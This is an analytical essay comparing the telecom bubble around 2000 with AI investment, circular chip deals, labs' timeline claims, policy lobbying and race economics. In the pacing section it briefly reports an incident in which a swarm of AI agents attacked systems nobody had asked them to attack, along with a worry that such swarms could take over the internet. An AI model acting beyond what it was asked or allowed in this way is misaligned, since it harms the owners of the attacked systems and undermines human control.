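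Network capacity can grow much faster than traffic. On the link between the United States and SWITCH, the Swiss academic network, traffic grew by 88% a year between May 1996 and February 2001, or about 20-fold in total. Capacity grew by 165% a year, or about 100-fold. Someone who treated the growth in capacity as growth in demand would have overestimated traffic about fivefold by the end of the period.

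WorldCom later conceded that traffic had rarely, if ever, doubled every 100 days, but denied meaning to mislead anyone. The internet pioneer Vint Cerf, by then a senior vice president there, called the figure an honest description of the orders UUNET was receiving. That defence doesn't cover what UUNET's chief operating officer, Kevin Boyne, told the Washington Post in September 2000, which was that internet "usage" had doubled every three months for the past five years. His claim was wrong, and it was clearly not about one company's capacity.

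### How one figure came to look like many

In April 1998 the U.S. Department of Commerce's *The Emerging Digital Economy* attributed the 100-day estimate to UUNET in its second chapter but stated it as fact in its introduction. The Associated Press then reported that traffic was doubling every 100 days, attributing the claim to "the government". The Federal Communications Commission, the US telecom regulator, repeated the figure too. Dreazen found that WorldCom was the only source for both government reports, so the three accounts did not independently confirm the figure.

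Other sellers also used the figure. Level 3 was building a fibre-optic network. When it discussed its third-quarter results for 2000 with financial analysts, its head, James Crowe, cited the doubling of traffic every three or four months as proof that the supply of fibre could not meet demand. If he had been right, Level 3 could have expected excellent profits.

Odlyzko later asked members of a network operators' mailing list what they had believed at the time, and *summary on Internet traffic growth History* (Young, 2010) reproduces his account of their answers. People who had worked on large networks since the early 1990s were sure by the end of the decade that the claim was false, but they did not say so in public. Some felt loyal to colleagues in a small profession. Genuity, another backbone company, kept quiet because an honest figure might have made it look as if it was losing market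 share. A company that reports a doubling seems to be falling behind if everyone believes that the market is growing tenfold.

AT&T's internet unit had told its customers that internet traffic was growing tenfold each year. Coffman and Odlyzko worked in AT&T's research laboratory, and when Odlyzko showed the unit's staff that traffic was only about doubling each year, many seemed disappointed. The unit's own traffic was growing fourfold each year, so the correction meant it was gaining market share. But the belief that it was falling behind had helped it get money from the rest of the company.

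These are recollections from people who chose to reply about a decade later, so they cannot show how common each motive was. Odlyzko saw a partial parallel in how engineers let top managers believe that data networks were congested when most were lightly used. In that case, he wrote, "few people were lying, but many had incentives to maintain delusions". If the same was true of the traffic claim, interested companies can spread a false forecast without much deliberate deception. Two researchers at a telecom company did much of the work that exposed the error, so an employer's interest does not always determine what its staff will find.

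For WorldCom, a forecast of enormous demand could attract investors, but it also attracted competitors, and more than a dozen companies built expensive networks. An established carrier might have made more money by persuading them that demand was low. Equipment suppliers had no such conflict, because every new competitor was another customer.

### Lending customers the money to buy

Equipment makers could increase their sales further through vendor financing, in which a supplier lends to customers or invests in them, and they use the money to buy its products. A supplier can take more risk on such a loan than a bank can. Suppose it lends a start-up $100 million to buy equipment that cost $60 million to make, and the start-up could not have bought it otherwise. If the start-up never repays, the supplier loses $60 million. Ignoring interest, the supplier breaks even on average if the chance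 of full repayment is 60%, while a bank that lent $100 million in cash would lose $40 million on average at the same odds. A supplier's willingness to lend is therefore weaker evidence of real demand than a bank's.

Lucent, formerly AT&T's equipment business, was the most aggressive lender in a group that included Nortel and Motorola, according to Tech Monitor. Lucent Technologies' *Form 10-K* (2001), its annual report to regulators, lists $8.1 billion in commitments to lend to customers or guarantee their debts as of September 2000. Tunguz, an investor who has compared Lucent with Nvidia, puts Nortel's customer financing at $3.1 billion and Cisco's promised loans at $2.4 billion. Lucent reported that some customers required suppliers to arrange long-term financing before they could bid for a project.

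Lucent could count a financed sale as revenue if it judged that payment was reasonably assured, so optimism about its customers' prospects raised its reported revenue as well as its lending. More seriously, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 2004) charged Lucent with fraudulently recording about $1.148 billion of revenue in the 2000 financial year. It also charged a former officer of Winstar, one of the start-ups Lucent had financed. Lucent settled and paid a $25 million penalty.

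Winstar filed for bankruptcy in April 2001, and the Australian phone company One.Tel collapsed the following month. Lucent had nearly finished building One.Tel's network and ended up owning it. By September 2001 customers had drawn $3 billion of Lucent's loans and guarantees, and Lucent had set aside $2.1 billion, or 70% of that, for expected losses. Its provisions for bad debts and customer financing were $2.2 billion that year and another $1.3 billion the next, according to *Exhibit 13* of its following annual report.

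The damage went beyond bad loans, because customers who still had money also stopped ordering. Lucent cut its growth outlook several times during 2000 and lost about 77% of its stock market value that year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lucent Secures $6.5 Billion in New Financing*. In 2001 it recorded the cost of cutting about 39,000 jobs. Its revenue fell from $37.9 billion in 1999 to $11.8 billion in 2002 by Tunguz's figures, although it had also sold or spun off several businesses.

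### Analysts paid by the other side

Investors who distrusted the sellers could turn to analysts at the large banks, but many of those banks earned fees from the same telecom companies. Jack Grubman of Salomon Smith Barney, the leading telecom analyst, recommended Level 3 in April 1998, shortly after the company first sold shares to the public. He compared bandwidth to an attic, which fills up however large it is. Salomon earned more than $790 million in investment banking revenue from the telecom companies he covered, according to an order by the Alabama Securities Commission (2003). The order also found that bankers pressed analysts for favourable ratings.

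Regulators punished this after the crash. SEC (2003) announced that Grubman would pay $15 million and be barred from the securities industry for life. Ten firms together paid about $1.4 billion and had to cut the links between their research and their investment banking, according to CNN Money's *Wall St. deal is finalized* (2003). According to the SEC, $432.5 million of that went to fund independent research.

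The settlement addressed analysts who were paid to be optimistic. It would not have corrected the incorrect traffic figure, because even an honest analyst could have taken that figure from a government report.

### Who forecasts demand for AI computing

Masayoshi Son spoke as a financier of computing capacity when he promised AGI "very, very soon" at the White House launch of the Stargate infrastructure project in January 2025. He added that artificial superintelligence would follow and that this was "the beginning of our golden age", as Hanna and Bender quote him. Sam Altman and Larry Ellison, the chairman of Oracle, stood beside him and President Trump.

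The three businessmen stood to gain in different ways. OpenAI needed computing power, Oracle sells it through its cloud business, and SoftBank invests in AI companies and the infrastructure they use. If AGI was near, the new data centres would soon be in demand. Son's company was also risking its own money, which suggests that he believed at least some of this. But he gave neither a year nor a definition of AGI, so outsiders cannot check "very, very soon" the way they could check UUNET's incorrect figure against measured traffic.

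Executives at the cloud companies often represent both an AI lab and a supplier of computing power. Mustafa Suleyman's prediction that AI would automate most office tasks by 2027 could help Microsoft sell both its Copilot assistant and the computing power that runs AI. Google has a similar interest in short timelines because it also rents computing power to others, including Anthropic, but Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in March 2025 that AGI was five to ten years away. Selling computing power therefore does not always lead a company's executives to predict a short timeline.

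Nvidia's interest resembles Lucent's rather than WorldCom's. A cloud company that talks up demand may encourage rivals to build competing data centres. Nvidia can sell chips to all of them, so it gains when people believe total demand will be high, whichever lab wins and whether or not anyone calls the result AGI.

### Following the money round a circular deal

In a circular deal, a supplier invests in a customer that spends the money on the supplier's products. The German broadcaster DW traces the pattern to Microsoft, which invested $10 billion in OpenAI after the success of ChatGPT and gained a key customer for its cloud services. Amazon and Alphabet, Google's parent company, later invested billions in Anthropic, which uses their cloud services and buys their chips.

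Nvidia's arrangements are larger. Under a plan described in TechSpot's *Nvidia's $4 trillion rise raises questions about financing its own customers*, it would invest $10 billion a year in OpenAI for a decade, and most of the money would pay for Nvidia hardware. One year of such a plan might work like this, with invented figures for the last two steps:

1. Nvidia pays OpenAI $10 billion for new shares.
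2. OpenAI spends $8 billion of it on Nvidia's chips.
3. Nvidia spends $2 billion making the chips.

Nvidia has reported $8 billion in sales and owns shares priced at $10 billion, but it has paid out only $4 billion more than it received. If OpenAI fails and the shares become worthless, Nvidia loses $4 billion. This assumes that OpenAI would not have bought the chips without the investment. If it would have, the investment created no sales, and Nvidia has risked the full $10 billion.

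OpenAI can use the chips to serve paying customers. But the $8 billion isn't evidence that outsiders want Nvidia's chips, because Nvidia supplied the money. Nvidia's forecast of demand is therefore partly based on its own plans to fund purchases.

A supplier's backing can also help a customer borrow. In 2025 Nvidia owned about 7% of CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out Nvidia's chips. Fortune (2025) reported that start-ups often had to pay as much as 15% a year to borrow for data centres, while a company like Microsoft might pay 6% to 9%, and that an Nvidia stake could reduce the rate significantly. On a $10 billion loan, a fall from 15% to 9% would save $600 million a year. Jay Goldberg, an analyst at Seaport Global Securities, compared this to asking one's parents to co-sign a mortgage. Lenders have less protection than the comparison suggests, because a shareholder, unlike a co-signer,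 normally hasn't promised to repay the loan.

In a leaked memo, Nvidia rejected the comparison with Lucent and said that it did not rely on vendor financing. The two companies' deals do differ. Lucent mostly made loans, which its customers had to repay even when business was bad, while a customer that sells shares to Nvidia has nothing to repay and so is less likely to go bankrupt. In *Should recent AI financing deals be a cause for concern?*, the bank UBS accepted that the circular deals were significant but did not think they were large enough to repeat earlier bubbles. UBS benefits when clients keep investing, but its argument about scale is reasonable, because circular deals matter less if most of the chips go to companies that pay with their own profits.

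### The Bank of England's warning and the fall in shares

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, described AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warned that trouble in one part of the financial system was increasingly likely to spread to another. The Bank also credited AI investment with supporting global growth.

The Bank of England expected the hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies, to issue more than $305 billion of bonds in 2026, over twice as much as the year before, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). The Bank put their total debts and commitments at more than $4 trillion. EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026) explains that this figure includes leases, guarantees and purchase agreements as well as borrowed money.

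Some of these commitments do not appear as debt in the companies' accounts. For example, a separate company can borrow to build a data centre while a hyperscaler promises to lease it for years. The separate company owes the lenders but depends on the hyperscaler's rent to repay them. The Bank warned that such commitments could come under strain if expectations of AI revenue fell.

A circular deal makes that more dangerous. If a lab's sales disappoint and it orders fewer chips, the chip maker loses revenue and its stake in the lab loses value. The chip maker may then have less to invest in other labs, which would order fewer chips too. Each company could have looked safe on its own because it appeared to have several sources of money, but those sources all depended on the same forecast.

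The companies in the Nasdaq Composite, a US share index with many technology firms, lost more than $4 trillion in market value in the week before the Bank's report, though prices had partly recovered by the day it came out. Nvidia led the swings, which the Bank linked to uncertainty about how fast companies could build data centres and how much of the investment would turn into earnings. Neither concerns when AGI will arrive, so the fall in share prices is poor evidence that AI progress had slowed.

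### How far the comparison holds

| | Telecom around 2000 | AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence of growth | A traffic claim that came from one seller | Labs' sales, and independent tests of what AI can do |
| Who spends the money | Many start-ups, along with established carriers | Mostly rich cloud companies, along with labs |
| Suppliers' support for customers | Mainly loans and guarantees | Often purchases of shares |
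| What is left if demand comes late | Fibre that can wait for years | Chips that better ones soon replace |

The evidence of demand is much better now. Sales at one AI company, Anthropic, rose more than elevenfold in a year, close to the twelvefold annual growth that UUNET's claim wrongly implied for internet traffic in 2000. One measure of ability, METR's measure of the tasks AI can complete, has been doubling about every 110 days.

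The telecom record suggests two cautions about extending these trends. First, internet traffic did grow at such a rate for about two years, but then it slowed, partly because equipment makers could not supply the technology to carry more. Anthropic also expects its growth to slow. Second, UUNET was gaining market share, so its growth was a poor guide to everyone else's. OpenAI's sales have likewise grown far more slowly than Anthropic's, so a supplier that applied Anthropic's rate to the whole industry would repeat the mistake of those who applied UUNET's to the whole internet.

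Today's spenders can also survive a bigger mistake than the telecom start-ups could. The cloud companies have other profitable businesses, and Anthropic's operations generated cash in the first half of 2026. The weaker customers are more like the start-ups. OpenAI's commitments for chips and data centres are about 13 times its annualised revenue, and its recent results fell short of its projections. A supplier that counts those commitments as certain demand is relying on OpenAI's forecast of its own growth.

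The comparison is less favourable to AI on how long the equipment lasts. After the crash, telecom companies were using only 2.7% of the fibre installed in the United States, according to a research firm that Dreazen cites. That figure overstates the waste, because digging a trench is expensive and companies lay spare strands while it is open. Traffic would have had to grow 37-fold to use all the strands if each carried the same amount. That would take about five years if traffic doubled annually, or nearly 11 at the 40% a year that Cerf thought possible for 2003. Fibre can stay in the ground that long, but a chip that sat idle for five years would have to compete with several newer generations. The building and its power supply would keep more of their value.

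An AI supplier therefore has to be right about when demand will arrive as well as how large it will eventually be. This gives cloud companies a strong reason to forecast carefully, because they own the chips they buy. A chip maker that has already been paid has much less reason to do so, unless it has invested in the buyer.

Some forecasters treat the spending itself as evidence. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) at the research organisation RAND, describes capital investment as informed bets by people who stand to lose money. That is a fair reason to give a trillion-dollar industry's spending more weight than an interview. But the telecom companies also stood to lose money, and many invested after hearing the same traffic figure. The number of companies investing is therefore less informative than the number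 that checked demand for themselves. The study also recommends that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict. The traffic claim shows why it is also worth asking where an independent body got its numbers.

### Right about the internet, wrong about the investment

The people who expected the internet to transform the economy were largely right. In its 1998 report, the Commerce Department cited experts who thought a billion people might be online by 2005, up from 100 million, and roughly that many were. It also gave Amazon, which had sold $148 million worth of books in 1997, as an example of what was coming. Amazon is now one of the companies that rent computing power to Anthropic.

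Many investors in the networks lost nearly everything anyway. In *Growth of the Internet*, Coffman and Odlyzko date the crash to when investors realised how far capacity exceeded traffic. Coffman and Odlyzko thought demand might catch up within a few years, but that was too late for companies with debts to pay. The price of bandwidth fell by an average of 65% a year for two years, to about 12% of its earlier level. Level 3 survived, but its shares lost more than 95% of their value. Internet users and new online businesses benefited from the cheap capacity that those investors had paid for.

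AI could follow the same course even if AGI arrives soon. Competition might push down the price of computing power, or demand might come two years after the loans fall due. A listener should therefore judge a supplier's sales forecast separately from a forecast of what AI will be able to do. In 2001, someone who took the telecom crash as proof that the internet had been hype would have made a worse forecast than Coffman and Odlyzko, who expected traffic to keep doubling every year.

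## Asking governments for support, permits and lighter rules

Labs also need permits, favorable export rules and exemptions from the law, which only governments can give them. When they ask for these, they often claim both that AGI is near and that China may build it first. If both are true, a government that moves at its usual speed could lose the race. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello.

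The case for some requests depends heavily on when AGI arrives. Suppose a developer needs six years to get a power line approved and built. A line begun in 2025 would be ready in 2031, four years too late if AGI arrives in 2027 but four years early if it arrives in 2035. The timing also matters for restrictions on chip exports. If China needs until 2032 to make chips as good as American ones, withholding American chips could decide who leads in 2027 but would matter much less by 2040.

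### What the labs told the White House

In early 2025 the White House asked for advice on an AI Action Plan and received more than 8,700 submissions, according to TechTarget. Anthropic (2025) wrote that powerful AI "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". It used the term for systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, use a computer as people do, work alone for hours, days or weeks, and control laboratory equipment and robots.

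The company was less cautious elsewhere. Near the start of the submission, it wrote that powerful AI "will be built during this Administration", which ends in January 2029. In a summary on its website, Anthropic said it expected these systems to emerge "in late 2026 or early 2027". Here the company itself dropped the qualifications, as journalists had done with some of Amodei's other forecasts.

Anthropic used the forecast to ask for more electricity. It projected that by 2027 training a single frontier model would take about five gigawatts, roughly the output of five large nuclear reactors. It proposed a national target of 50 additional gigawatts for AI by 2027 and wanted federal agencies to speed up permits and power lines. Four months later, Anthropic's *Build AI in America* (2025) estimated that the AI sector would need at least 50 gigawatts by 2028. The later date does not prove that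 the company had changed its forecast, because the first figure was a target for new supply and the second was an estimate of demand.

OpenAI (2025) gave no date for AGI in its letter to officials. It wrote that America's AI sector was approaching AGI while the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030". The 2030 date refers to China's ambition, but a hurried official could easily mistake it for an AGI forecast. The letter also promised Americans the freedom to benefit from "AGI", while OpenAI's description of its proposals on its website said "AI as it advances". OpenAI had approved the letter for publication, so the public could read the bolder wording too.

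The two companies shared the belief that AGI is near, so that belief cannot explain why they asked for different policies. OpenAI proposed a voluntary partnership in which companies would share what they knew about AI risks and get protection from some state laws in return. Anthropic wanted the government to build up its own ability to test models, and said that if tests revealed critical national security risks, the law should require developers to check for them. OpenAI wanted to remove caps on how much computing power other countries could buy, while Anthropic wanted to extend export controls to the H20, a chip designed for sale to China, and to let fewer orders through without review.

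When the Action Plan appeared, Anthropic welcomed its commitment to faster permits and said that many of the plan's recommendations reflected the company's advice. This overlap is weak evidence that the timeline persuaded anyone, because the administration had made energy supply a priority on its first day, before Anthropic submitted its advice.

### Overriding state laws

In its letter, OpenAI complained of "781 and counting" AI bills in the states. It asked for preemption, in which federal law overrides state law, and acknowledged that this would take an act of Congress. TechTarget reported that Google also wanted to preempt what it called "a chaotic patchwork" of state rules on frontier AI. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI’s Preemption Request Highlights State Laws’ Downsides* (2025) notes that preemption could eliminate all the pending bills at once.

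The burden is smaller than the number suggests, because most bills never become law. But even a few conflicting laws could be costly for a company that offers one model nationwide.

A short timeline can support either side of this dispute. If AGI is three years away, conflicting state rules could slow American companies when speed matters most. But if Congress blocked those rules, it might remove the only ones in force just as the technology became dangerous. Amodei made an argument like the second in the New York Times in June 2025, opposing a proposed ten-year ban on state AI rules because AI was advancing too fast.

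### The backstop that OpenAI disowned

OpenAI briefly seemed to want the government to share its financial risk. On 5 November 2025 its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, told a Wall Street Journal conference that a federal "backstop" could help companies finance AI chips. Under a backstop, taxpayers would repay the lenders if the borrower could not. Friar withdrew the remark within hours, saying OpenAI was not seeking a backstop. The next day Altman said the company neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres, though it had discussed loan guarantees for American chip factories.

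OpenAI kept its other requests. Nine days before Friar spoke, OpenAI (2025) had written to the White House about power and infrastructure and praised a federal move to streamline the state-by-state processes that delay energy projects. If demand comes late, faster approval leaves most of the loss with investors, whereas a guarantee would pass some of it to taxpayers.

A guarantee would also make a company's spending weaker evidence of what its executives believe. In the earlier costly-signal example, being believed was worth 10 units to the company, but a computing contract would cost it 15 if AGI was late. If taxpayers covered 6 of the 15, the contract would cost the company only 9, so it would be worth signing even for an executive who was certain that AGI would be late.

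### When a near date invites limits

Officials who believe that AGI is near may decide to restrict the companies building it. In September 2026 the AI executive Dario Amodei asked them to do so in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He gave two reasons for slowing the rate at which companies improve their models. The first was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about that summer because it was increasingly helping to build its successors. The second was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei worried that in 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could be capable of taking over the entire internet.

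He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier lab gives independent evaluators the kind of access its employees have.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where competition law gets in the way.
3. Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed itself to the first step immediately, whether or not its competitors did the same. This is better evidence of sincerity than a call for rules that would bind everyone, because the company gave up some secrecy and got no concession in return. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) reported that evaluators had started work. It also proposed legislation with audits and a speed limit on AI that improves itself, but rejected a complete pause as infeasible and undesirable.

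Amodei hoped to gain "even an extra year or two" for safety research, but slowing down could be expensive. In the earlier valuation example, a two-year delay would reduce the lab's value by 31%, from $579 billion to $402 billion. To make up for that loss, the delay would have to raise the lab's chance of winning from 20% to about 29%, for example by holding back competitors. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing need not sacrifice "commercial advantage", so he evidently did not expect Anthropic to fall behind its competitors.

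Anthropic listed other political problems in its prospectus, where risks took up about 94 of roughly 300 pages, according to Nolan's *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026). In February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company refused to let the military use its models for every lawful purpose. The Department of War then designated the company a supply-chain risk. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but an appeals panel upheld the designation in September. Anthropic warned investors that the dispute could damage its reputation and lead customers to delay purchases or not buy at all.

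That dispute was about mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, and timeline claims did not cause it. But Nolan also lists nationalisation among the political risks, and a near date for AGI matters more to that risk. A government that expects AGI in three years might think it has to seize a lab, which it would have little reason to do if it expected AGI in 30.

### Are warnings of disaster advertising?

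Amodei's essay came days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, and many critics suspected that the talk of danger served the companies. The technology critic Paris Marx (2026), in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, argues that predictions of catastrophe generate press and impress potential investors, and that the companies' effect on the environment is the greater threat. Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) similarly argues that a technology powerful enough to destroy humanity also looks worth an enormous investment. Serazio's *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026) agrees that the warnings can work as a sales pitch.

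Warnings work as advertising only if investors conclude from the danger that AI is powerful, and value that power more than they fear the consequences. Suppose a warning persuades them that the lab in the valuation example has a 22% chance of success instead of 20%, but also that new rules will delay it by a year. Its value falls from $579 billion to about $530 billion. With that delay, the warning raises the lab's value only if it lifts the chance of success above 24%. If investors expect no new rules, any increase in the chance raises the value, so the advertising theory is strongest where governments are least likely to act.

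Anthropic's record listing two months after Amodei's essay shows that warnings need not frighten investors away, but not that they attracted any, because the company's revenue was also growing extremely fast. By then investors could judge AI's power from sales and independent tests, so they had less to learn from a frightening essay than they would have had in 2023.

Other critics think the warnings are a distraction. AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* points out that neither a 2016 US government document nor a 2021 European Commission one listed societal collapse among AI's risks, but that by September 2023 the Commission's president was repeating warnings about existential risk. *AGI Hype* explains how companies might gain from this change. If AGI never comes, rules written for it will restrict nobody, and companies can sell ordinary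 AI with little supervision of matters such as copyright.

That is a coherent motive, but officials had another reason to change their minds, because ChatGPT had come out in the meantime. OpenAI's 2025 letter does not fit the theory well either. In it, OpenAI asked to keep training models on copyrighted work and made copyright one of the main subjects, which a company trying to keep officials from thinking about copyright would be unlikely to do.

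*AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, by the writer Scott Alexander (2026), rejects the advertising and distraction theories and the charge that companies want rules that shut out competitors. Alexander cites worried experts outside the companies and statements executives made before they had companies to promote. He adds that such plots would be "incredibly dumb". An executive who wanted only good publicity could have talked about cures for diseases, and the public reaction to warnings of extinction gives Alexander's point some support. Merchant (2026), in *The politics and possibilities of ‘AI could kill us all’*, does not believe that AI will exterminate humanity, but thinks the idea may help fuel the movement against the AI companies.

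But executives could still adopt a foolish plan, and they may misjudge how the public will react. They can also believe a warning and notice that it is useful. People who fear AI don't necessarily find Amodei alarmist. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

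### Who would pay for the rules?

According to Alexander, the most popular charge is regulatory capture, in which an industry bends regulation to its own advantage. Critics with very different politics make it. Stoller (2026), in *Under Cover Of AI Doomsday, Big Tech Is Writing Its Own Rules*, says the immediate danger is letting the people who build AI decide how to govern it. LaChance (2026), in *Mollie Hemingway*, quotes the conservative journalist Mollie Hemingway speaking of a plan to "keep anybody else out for decades to come". Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI*, wants the government to regulate AI without leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

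In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) argues against Amodei in particular. He agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but observes that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to list its shares when Amodei, its chief executive, proposed slowing everyone down. This objection holds even if Amodei is sincere. Reason's *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026) also focuses on results, arguing that fear of superintelligence is making the industry more consolidated and less transparent.

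Regulatory capture requires rules that hurt new competitors more than established companies. If an annual audit cost every developer $50 million, it would take less than 0.1% of Anthropic's recent annualized revenue of $67 billion, but half the revenue of a start-up that earns $100 million. If the law exempted companies with less than $500 million in revenue, the start-up would pay nothing until the audit cost no more than 10% of its revenue. Critics can therefore look for capture by checking which companies a law exempts.

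Costs that rise with the size of a project are much less of a barrier. *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, a reply to another of Alexander's essays, cites his estimate that safety regulation adds at most 1–2% to the cost of training a model. If so, a company spending $1 billion on training would pay at most $20 million more. The cost of computing power would keep out far more competitors than the rules would.

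The proposals differ in whom they would help:

| Proposal | Effect on leading labs | Effect on new competitors |
|---|---|---|
| Override state AI laws | Lower compliance costs | Lower costs too, perhaps by more relative to revenue |
| Faster power and building permits | Large benefit, because they need the most power | Some benefit if computing power becomes cheaper to rent |
| Stricter chip export controls | Weaker Chinese competition | Same benefit for American companies, but Chinese ones lose access to chips |
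| Audits at a fixed price | Negligible cost | Heavy cost unless small companies are exempt |
| Evaluators inside frontier labs | Less secrecy | No cost until they reach the frontier |
| Same speed limit for every company | Slower progress, but a protected lead | Little chance to catch up |
| Limit only on the most advanced models | Loss of some or all of their lead | More time to catch up |

Most of what the labs requested in 2025 would have lightened the burden on newcomers too, so it does not fit the usual account of regulatory capture. Export controls fit better, though they exclude foreign companies rather than American start-ups.

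Pacing could preserve a leading company's advantage or erode it, depending on the rule. Suppose Anthropic is six months ahead of a competitor. If both companies may improve their models only at the same fixed rate, the competitor stays six months behind. If Anthropic has to stop at a certain level of ability until evaluators approve its model, the competitor can catch up while Anthropic waits. Amodei's September proposal for "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress" could take either form.

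Karpf notes that Altman and Elon Musk both responded favourably to the essay, and Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI also wants to pace. Companies that are behind would have good reason to oppose a rule that kept them behind, so their support is evidence that the plan doesn't serve Anthropic alone. The plan could still serve the leading labs as a group, since all of them could benefit from a rule that kept out a newcomer.

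## What a timeline claim tells rival laboratories

Competing labs also hear each other's timeline claims. If one lab announces that it will build AGI by 2028, a competitor might give up because it thinks it cannot catch up. It might instead conclude that AGI is closer than it thought and spend more, or propose that both companies slow down. An executive who hopes to make a rival give up could easily prompt it to spend more.

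### Why a follower might give up

In *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race*, Harris and Vickers (1985) studied two competitors for a prize that goes entirely to the first to finish. They found that the winner often behaves exactly as if it had no rival.

For example, suppose two labs are racing to build AGI, which is worth $6.5 billion to the winner. They take turns, and on each turn a lab can take one step for $1 billion, two steps for $4 billion, or none. The leader is two steps from the finish and moves first, while the follower is three steps away. After the leader takes one step, even two steps would leave the follower one short, and the leader would finish on the next turn. The follower therefore spends nothing, and the leader wins by taking one step at a time, for a total of $2 billion. If the follower had also been two steps away, the leader would have had to take both steps at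 once, for $4 billion, to avoid being overtaken.

In the same model, a follower can win despite its distance from the leader if it values the prize more, is more patient or makes progress more cheaply. A rich company that starts late therefore has less reason to give up than a start-up in the same position.

Research also involves luck, which gives a follower some hope. When Harris and Vickers (1987) added luck to a model of the race in *Racing with Uncertainty*, the leader still made more effort than the follower, but both tried harder as the gap narrowed. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* shows that a tiny lead can keep a competitor out, but that competition can be vigorous if a follower has a chance of leaping ahead. AI labs have good reason to expect such leaps, since OpenAI had the first hit product in ChatGPT and Anthropic has since overtaken it in revenue.

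### How much a follower should spend

Suppose AGI is worth $100 billion to whichever of two labs builds it first, and the leader has committed itself to spending $25 billion. If the labs are level, each lab's chance of winning equals its share of their total spending. A lead makes the leader's money count for more: twice as much if it is six months ahead, three times at 12 months and four times at 18. If h is that multiple and the follower spends x billion dollars, its chance of winning is x / (x + 25h). Its expected profit is highest when

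x = 50√h − 25h

| Lead the follower believes in | Follower's best spending | Chance of winning | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $25.0 billion | 50% | $25.0 billion |
| 6 months | $20.7 billion | 29% | $8.6 billion |
| 12 months | $11.6 billion | 13% | $1.8 billion |
| 18 months | Nothing | 0% | Nothing |

The follower quits if it believes the leader is 18 months ahead, because even its first $1 billion would buy slightly less than a 1% chance of the prize. A leader that is really six months ahead could therefore raise its chance of winning from 71% to 100% by persuading the follower that the gap is 18 months. News of a setback has the opposite effect, since a follower that cuts its estimate of the gap from 12 months to six should spend nearly twice as much.

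A claim that AGI is near also raises the apparent value of the prize. At a discount rate of 20%, expecting AGI about four years sooner doubles its present value. Suppose the leader announces a short timeline to deter a follower that thinks it is six months behind in a race for $100 billion. If the announcement convinces the follower that it is 18 months behind and that the prize is worth $200 billion today, the follower should double its spending to $41 billion.

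An executive who wants to discourage rivals should therefore claim a large lead rather than say that AGI is close. Most of the best-known timeline claims are about how close AGI is. Elon Musk, for example, did not say whose AI would fulfil his forecast for the end of 2025. Anthropic did predict an uncatchable lead in a 2023 document for investors, but its rivals kept competing.

### Announcing a product before it exists

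Economists have also studied companies that announce products long before they can sell them. In *Installed Base and Compatibility*, Farrell and Saloner (1986) considered goods that become more useful as more people use compatible ones, such as a computer system with its own software. If a company announces a new system early, some buyers wait for it instead of joining a rival's existing network. That network then grows more slowly, and the new product may already have buyers waiting when it launches. Farrell and Saloner found that the effect on welfare was ambiguous.

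Buyers in their model believe the announcements, and the announcements are true. In *Vaporware* (1996), Levy, an economist at the US Federal Trade Commission, examines when a company would lie. In Levy's model, buyers do not know whether an upgrade will arrive early or late. A company whose upgrade is late can announce an early date and take customers from its rival. It can keep an advantage even after missing the date, because its network of users has grown. The lie works only if buyers already thought the early date likely, so the company is using up its reputation for honesty. Choi, Kristiansen and Nahm (2010), in another article called *Vaporware*, likewise found that concern for reputation can make an announcement partly informative even when making it costs nothing.

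In practice, companies often miss the dates they announce. Bayus, Jain and Rao (2001) studied 123 important software products that companies had announced in advance between 1985 and 1995, and 47% were more than three months late. The delays could reflect deliberate deception or just the ordinary difficulty of software projects. In a 1995 survey of 8,000 American software projects by the Standish Group, a research firm, 84% ran late, went over budget or lacked planned features. Missing a date can also be expensive, as 101 companies that announced delays lost an average of 5.25% of their market value (Hendricks and Singhal, 1997).

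An early announcement can also alert competitors to an opportunity. *Vaporware, Suddenware, and Trueware* models an established company and a possible entrant, each with a private estimate of how promising a new market is. If the established company is poor at forecasting and would gain little extra demand from an announcement, it does best to bluff about its plans. If it is good at forecasting, the entrant would learn from its announcement that the market is worth entering, so it keeps quiet unless the extra demand is large enough to make up for that.

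Frontier labs resemble the model's good forecasters because they see results that outsiders cannot. Under the model, if their main aim were to deter rivals, they would probably say little about AGI. Their public claims make more sense as attempts to win over investors, recruits and customers, even though competitors hear them too.

### OpenAI's target for March 2028

In autumn 2025 OpenAI set goals of building an AI system with the abilities of a research intern by September 2026 and a fully autonomous AI researcher, capable of running its own projects, by March 2028, The Decoder reported. Sam Altman added that "we may totally fail at this goal", according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*.

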